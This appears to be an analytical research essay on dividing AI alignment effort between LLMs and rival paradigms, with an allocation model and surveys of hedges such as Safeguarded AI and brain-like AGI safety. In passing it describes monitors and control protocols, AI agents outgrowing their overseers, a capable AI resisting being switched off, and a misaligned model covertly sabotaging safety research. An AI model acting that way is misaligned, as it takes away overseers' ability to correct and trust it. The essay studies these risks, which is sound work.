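Byrnes argues that brain-like AI, unlike LLMs, would not by default learn how to behave by imitating people. It would learn a great deal about human behavior, but would use that knowledge to pursue its own goals. In his view, people are kind to one another partly because the brain has innate social drives, and nobody yet knows how to program the equivalent. If he is also right that such AI would progress very quickly, developers would have little time to work out how. The same concern applies to Silver's superlearner.

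This advantage of LLMs may be shrinking. Korbak and colleagues note that earlier LLMs were trained almost entirely on data that people had written or judged, while reasoning models also learn from automatic rewards. An LLM that got most of its abilities from automatic rewards could be closer to the boat-racing agents than Marblestone's argument suggests. Rivals to LLMs should therefore be compared with the LLMs that companies will be building when the rivals are ready, not with those of 2023.

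Some new designs could also be safer. LeCun has long argued that a system that plans toward an explicit objective is easier to control than an LLM, because its designers can add constraints that every plan must satisfy. A JEPA robot gets its goals from its operator, which would be an improvement over goals that emerge from training in ways nobody understands. But a constraint such as "stay away from people" works only if the encoder keeps track of people, and in one H-JEPA experiment the encoder lost track of the robot's own arm.

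A different architecture might also be easier to inspect. Wang and Reid gave their models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words the lens could recover. It recovered an average of 6.7 from Mamba-2's memory and 2.1 from Pythia. A state-space model such as Mamba-2 must keep everything it will need in a fixed-size memory, which gives inspectors an obvious place to look. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because transformers like Pythia can use stored information about every earlier token, which the lens did not examine.

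Symbolic systems are the strongest candidates for transparency. AlexNot's answer to a puzzle is a short program that anyone with some training can read, and people could follow how the expert systems of the 1980s reached their decisions. An LLM that handed its most important decisions to a symbolic component might be easier to oversee than an LLM alone. But those systems were readable partly because they were small and could do little. Nobody has built a symbolic system with anything like the general abilities of an LLM, and one with hundreds of millions of learned rules might be as hard to understand as a neural network with as many weights.

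## How to divide alignment work between the current paradigm and others

Some alignment methods would carry over to other kinds of AI and others would not, so researchers have to decide how much effort to put into hedges, meaning work that would be useful mainly if developers build AGI with a different paradigm. Here, "the current paradigm" means LLMs. Most alignment researchers now study LLMs, but the best-known argument for concentrating on existing methods dates from 2016, before the transformer existed.

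### Christiano's case for prosaic AGI

Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should probably focus most on "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built with known techniques and no new idea about how intelligence works. He claimed only that its chance was above 10%. Learning algorithms with a lot of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with programs whose designers had to understand how to think, and he knew of no convincing argument that this success would stop short of AGI.

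His main point was that research could begin at once. People could already write a program that might become superhuman with enough computation and some adjustment, so they knew roughly what they would have to align. The alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on details such as the network's design. Even if the right method depended entirely on an unknown detail, there would be a limit to how much learning it in advance could help. Suppose the most likely possibility has probability p. Researchers who work only on that possibility will do useful work with probability p, so knowing the detail would make them at most 1/p times as productive. With four equally likely designs, they would be at most four times as productive. This limit applies only to designs that researchers can describe, because they can't work on one that nobody has conceived.

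Christiano also doubted that waiting would help. By definition, developers could build prosaic AGI without learning anything deep about intelligence, so they might end up with a very capable system and no better idea of how to align it. He imagined companies run entirely by reinforcement learning agents that maximize profit. The shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled the computers and the reward signal, but the agents might eventually become more powerful than the shareholders and the police.

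The possibility of early AGI strengthened the case for working on the current paradigm. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work mattered perhaps ten times as much if AGI arrived within 15 years as if it came later, because many more people would have time to contribute before a later AGI. An early AGI was also more likely to be prosaic. Even if AGI needed a new idea, it would probably use many existing techniques, so some of the work would carry over.

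Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought that nobody could align prosaic AGI without understanding intelligence much better. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because one would have to rule out every possible approach. This is Stanford's objection applied to alignment methods. Christiano added that if the MIRI researchers were right, strong evidence of this would be extremely valuable, since developers would then know that they could not catch up on alignment after building AGI.

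### What has happened since 2016

LLMs fit Christiano's description well, since their developers made a lot of progress with neural networks, more data and more computation, without a theory of intelligence. He was less accurate about the details, because he expected a superhuman prosaic AGI to come mostly from reinforcement learning, whereas LLMs got much of their ability from imitating human text.

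Some of the work he favored survived this surprise. In 2017 he and his colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of behavior and the system learns to produce what they prefer. Developers later applied it to LLMs. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history based on a dataset of 323 events, estimates that the number of papers on the method rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. An alignment method can survive a large change within deep learning, although this one still needed a neural network that learns from rewards.

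The same dataset shows that the field has moved toward work on existing systems. Work on foundations and strategy made up 67% of the recorded events from 2005 to 2013 and 6% from 2024 to 2026. The first figure rests on only nine events, and the category includes forecasting and general thinking about humanity's future, so the percentages make the direction of the change clear but don't measure how many people worked on other paradigms. MIRI itself turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

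Christiano made his case when prosaic AGI was comparatively neglected. Steven Byrnes now uses similar reasoning to argue for safety work on brain-like AI. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he writes that nobody knows which algorithm AGI will use, so different safety researchers should prepare for different possibilities. He adds that brain-like AI gets far fewer resources than LLMs.

### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

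Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, which developers could put into practice quickly whenever they needed to. Some theoretical methods might offer stronger guarantees, but nobody knows whether they will be ready in time, so Shah and colleagues mainly choose measures that fit the way companies already train models. Examples include debate and a lightweight monitor that checks everything the model does and sends the most suspicious cases for a more intensive review.

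This protects against AGI that arrives early, but much less against AGI that takes an unfamiliar form. Shah and colleagues accept that if a new paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be suitable and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. If progress in the current paradigm stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but the danger would also decrease.

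Their broad definition of the paradigm gives them some protection, because some of their methods do not depend on LLMs. The essay *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk* is about whether work on LLMs would help if the first dangerous AI were something else. A commenter on it points out that much of the work on AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a misaligned system, assumes only that the AI is a program running on a computer. Developers could use these measures on brain-like AI, but they would still have to work out what to reward it for.

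Shah and colleagues prefer to wait for more evidence before addressing dangers that depend on abilities AI does not yet have. They expect to see such abilities coming because they assume that AI will not improve in large jumps unless its inputs also jump. In April 2025 they put off dealing with AI that edits its own weights and with the possibility that a system's goals might drift as it forms new concepts while reasoning. For the second danger, they recommended watching how well AI learns new skills, which the ARC-AGI tests measure. By the end of 2026, a research model had edited its own weights and GPT-6 Astra had done well on ARC-AGI-3. These results weakened the grounds for waiting, although the edits brought only a modest improvement and a high test score is not evidence that a model's goals have changed. Because the grounds weakened in less than two years, the strategy works only if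 someone regularly checks whether they still hold.

### A simple allocation model

Suppose the field has a fixed amount of effort and spends a share x of it on hedges and the rest on LLMs. Let p be the probability that the first AGI is not an LLM. Let the stakes s be how much good alignment work matters in that case compared with the LLM case. Let a be the chance that hedging work applies to the system people build, relative to the same chance for work on LLMs.

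Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The expected value is

V = p·s·a·ln(x) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − x).

At the best split, moving a little effort from one side to the other makes no difference, so

p·s·a / x = (1 − p) / (1 − x),

which gives

x = p·s·a / (p·s·a + 1 − p).

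Each scenario should get effort in proportion to its probability, its stakes and the chance that the work applies. If a new paradigm has a 25% chance of reaching AGI first and the other factors are equal, work on it should get 25% of the effort. But that work is less likely to apply than work on the current paradigm. If it is 0.3 times as likely to apply, its share falls to (0.25 × 0.3) / (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75), or 9%. If the stakes are also twice as high, perhaps because the new kind of AI would be more dangerous, the share rises to 17%.

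The earlier estimates of the chance that a new paradigm reaches general intelligence first ranged from 11% to 70%, so the table includes other values of p.

| Chance that a new paradigm is first | Other factors equal | Hedges 0.3 times as likely to apply | Same, with doubled stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 11% | 4% | 7% |
| 25% | 25% | 9% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 23% | 38% |

These shares depend on the assumption about returns. If results grow with the square root of effort, so that four times the effort gives twice the results, the best shares in the 25% row become 10%, 1% and 4%. Returns then diminish more slowly than under the logarithmic formula, so it makes more sense to concentrate on the likelier scenario. Under the logarithmic formula, having no hedges is infinitely bad, so they always get some of the effort unless p, s or a is exactly zero. Nobody has measured the returns to alignment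 research, so the percentages are rough guides.

### Who is already working on what

The formula gives a target for the whole field, but where a funder's next grant should go depends on what other people are already doing. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, which adjusts the behavior of LLMs through training. It estimates that one to five people work on brain-like AGI safety and three on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical program. Three more theoretical programs that could apply to other kinds of AI have between one and ten people each.

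These five small programs have between 7 and 38 people in total, or 1% to 7% of the combined headcount of these programs and iterative alignment. The share would be smaller if we also counted interpretability and other research on LLMs. However, Arb Research lists eight names for agent foundations but gives no staff estimate for the field as a whole. Its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the 500 people in iterative alignment include company teams that also make LLMs more useful as products. These problems are too small to account for the imbalance.

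Suppose that 20 people work on hedges and 500 on LLMs. With a 25% chance of a new paradigm and hedges 0.3 times as likely to apply, the 9% target would be about 47 of the 520 people. The next researcher would add 0.075/20 to the expected value by working on hedges and 0.75/500 by working on LLMs, so hedging would be 2.5 times as useful. The two choices would be about equally good if the chance of a new paradigm were 11%, so the case for more hedging requires taking a new paradigm fairly seriously, but not believing that LLMs will fail.

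The division of money is even less clear. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts about $764 million in individual grants since the field began, including $74 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). If all $74 million went to ARIA's Safeguarded AI program and we count that program as a hedge, it alone received almost 10% of the total. If we instead classify it as work that helps with any kind of AI, hedges may have received very little. The total also leaves out what companies spend on their own staff, most of which goes to work on LLMs.

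### Timing and work that helps in both cases

The model treats work done now as equally valuable in both scenarios. But if new paradigms will mostly take longer to reach AGI, researchers will have more time to prepare for them later. If none could arrive within 15 years and we apply Christiano's factor of ten, a 25% chance of a new paradigm would justify spending only 3% of today's effort on hedges, even ones certain to apply. That adjustment is too strong if there is a substantial chance of a new paradigm within ten years. It also suits interpretability tools better than mathematical theory, because researchers can fit a tool to a new network fairly quickly once the network exists, while a theory may need decades.

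The model also puts every project into one of two categories, but some research would help in both scenarios. At the best split, an extra hour on hedges is worth as much as an extra hour on LLMs. Suppose an hour of shared work is b times as useful in each scenario as an hour of work specialized for that scenario. Because the shared hour helps in both, it is worth 2b times as much as a specialized hour, so shared work is the better choice whenever b is above one half. This holds for any kind of diminishing returns, not just logarithmic ones, provided that the field is already near the best split.

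Debate and protection against theft are good candidates for work that would apply to other paradigms, and interpretability may be another. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk* argues that any general AI will need only a small part of its knowledge for a given task, so researchers could focus on the few active parts, whatever the system's design. If different AI systems also learn similar concepts, researchers may be able to translate an unfamiliar system's concepts into those of an LLM and study them in the LLM. Both ideas are unproven, and even moderate changes to the transformer have already made some tools misleading. But researchers could start making tools more general now by testing each new one on several designs.

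### The main hedges today

**Agent foundations** is the study of what it means for any system to have goals, make decisions or form concepts. A useful theorem in this field would apply both to LLMs and to an unknown successor. One problem, called tiling, is to find the conditions under which an AI that rewrites itself will produce a version that keeps its goals and passes them on in turn. In the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy and about two colleagues are developing a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI, so that they can define precisely what it would mean for the two to be aligned.

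The field is small but still active, and Arb Research lists ten of its publications and posts from 2025. The field's weakness is that its theory is far from a working system. Someone with a perfect definition of alignment would still have to find out whether a particular network satisfied it.

**Brain-like AGI safety** is closer to a specific design. Byrnes expects that the developers of such an AI will not know what to write for its reward function, the code that determines what the system finds rewarding. Crude reward functions will probably work well enough at first, because developers can switch the system off and try again when it misbehaves. This trial and error will become dangerous once the system is capable enough to resist. Byrnes wants those developers to find clear explanations and workable ideas when they look for help. His aim resembles that of DeepMind's anytime approach, but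 for a system that doesn't exist yet.

Byrnes has two outline plans, and he says both have "severe issues". One is to plant good desires in the AI at some point in its training and hope that they last. He worries that they may not, because the AI's concepts will change as it keeps learning. The other is to work out how the brain produces compassion and respect for social norms, and to build something similar into the reward function. But those instincts may make people behave well only because the people around them have roughly equal power and think at the same speed. An AI might have neither constraint. In December 2025, Byrnes planned to spend 2026 either making progress on the problem or showing that it has no solution. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* still describes the choice of reward function as an open problem.

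**Safeguarded AI** tries to let people rely on an AI's work without trusting the AI. People and AI systems first write a mathematical model of something like a power grid, and a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. An AI then proposes a plan for running the grid and supplies a certificate that the plan meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks the certificate. Checking a certificate can be much easier than finding one, and the check works equally well whether an LLM or some other system produced the plan and certificate. But it doesn't guarantee that the grid will run safely if the model is wrong or the specification leaves out something important.

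ARIA originally planned to pay for specialized AI that could use these tools, but it dropped that part of the program. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then ran the program, explains that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the program needed would soon arrive without its help. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reports that £18 million intended for training models went to the mathematical tools instead. The program, which runs until the end of 2027, had also hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its work. By May 2026 it considered timely agreement less likely and had turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

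ARIA had assumed that general-purpose models would not be good enough in time, but they improved faster than it expected. The part of its work that did not depend on who built the AI kept its value.

### Objections to hedging

It is mostly true that nobody can prepare for a system that nobody has imagined. Shah and colleagues make a similar point when they write that an effective plan requires some basic idea of how people will develop AI. But people have already described the neglected alternatives, which makes them easier to prepare for, and the history of AI suggests that the next paradigm may well be one of them. The model can treat the two groups separately. Suppose the 25% consists of 15% for rivals that people have already described and 10% for everything else. If hedging work is half as likely as LLM work to apply to the known rivals and one-twentieth as likely to apply to the rest,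 the known rivals should get 9% of the effort and the unknown ones 0.6%. A good hedge would then consist mostly of work on specific proposals. For the unknown rivals, general theory and security are probably the best anyone can do.

Others expect to have time to prepare later. This is plausible if LLMs stall well short of AGI, because hundreds of alignment researchers could then change direction. It is much less plausible if a rival paradigm develops with little attention and then improves quickly in existing data centers. Byrnes's experience also suggests that the work can be slow. He has had funding since August 2022 and still has no plan he trusts. One researcher's difficulties don't show how long a team of fifty would need, but they suggest that nobody should count on solving the problem in a few months.

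A more serious objection is that AI could do this research itself by the time anyone needs it. Shah and colleagues expect AI to eventually do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety. ARIA's decision supports this view, because ARIA would otherwise have wasted money on abilities that arrived anyway. Models that can prove famous conjectures may also be able to solve many of the mathematical problems in agent foundations, once someone has stated them properly.

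But people would still have to choose the problems and judge the answers. An alignment proposal for a new paradigm could look excellent but fail because it relied on an unnoticed feature of LLMs, and probably only someone who understood the new paradigm would catch the mistake. Shah and colleagues also warn that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research in ways that would be hard to detect. And if AI makes research much faster, it may also find the new paradigm sooner. This objection is therefore a good reason to postpone routine work that AI will soon do cheaply, but not to postpone defining the problems, designing ways to test proposed solutions and training people to judge them.

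Finally, research on other paradigms could help people build them. Someone who explained exactly how brain-like AI might go wrong could reveal how to make it work. The risk depends on the topic. According to Byrnes, developers are missing the learning algorithm, so his work on the reward function should add little to what they can do, although a system that behaved better would be easier to sell. Publishing a better learning algorithm to study its safety would be much harder to justify. Work on the current paradigm has the same problem. ARIA will release its tools freely and hopes that AI companies will use them to train models that reason better, which could make the checking more useful but also make the models more powerful.

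### Signs that should change the split

The right division will change as evidence comes in. The most useful evidence is observable before AGI arrives and would be surprising if LLMs, or rival approaches, were as promising as their supporters think.

| Observation | What it would change | Where effort should move |
|---|---|---|
| A system that is not an LLM learns an unfamiliar job better than the best LLM, at similar cost | A new paradigm becomes more likely | To that kind of system |
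| Much larger training runs stop improving LLMs at ordinary work | A new paradigm becomes more likely, but AGI is probably further away | To hedges, especially slow theoretical work |
| Someone publishes a rival learning algorithm that works on a small scale | Hedging work is more likely to apply | To that algorithm |
| A leading company gives a large share of its training computation to another design | A new paradigm becomes more likely and could arrive soon | To measures that could be ready quickly |
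| An LLM keeps getting better at a job for months after release | LLMs become more likely to reach AGI first | To LLMs whose weights keep changing |
| An LLM reinvents and extends a subject missing from its training | Byrnes's main objection to LLMs weakens | Away from hedges |

Some of these would justify a large change. If people give a new paradigm a 25% chance of being first, and then observe something three times as likely if a new paradigm will be first as if LLMs will be, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 50%. If hedging work is still 0.3 times as likely to apply, its share rises from 9% to 23%. If researchers instead learn how a rival works, and hedging work becomes 0.8 times as likely to apply, its share rises to 21% with the chance still at 25%. If both happen, its share rises to 44%.

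A single impressive demonstration should usually count for less than this, because LLM companies and their rivals will both show their systems on tasks that suit them. Funders could protect themselves by choosing the tests and thresholds in advance, and by setting aside some money to move quickly when a system passes.

How companies allocate computation may be the most informative sign, because they risk a great deal of money when they train a large model, but it is also the easiest to hide. A company that had found something better than an LLM would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret. Outside evaluators who already review companies' internal data could ask what kinds of system each company is training and how much computation each kind uses. They could then report a large shift without revealing how the new system works.
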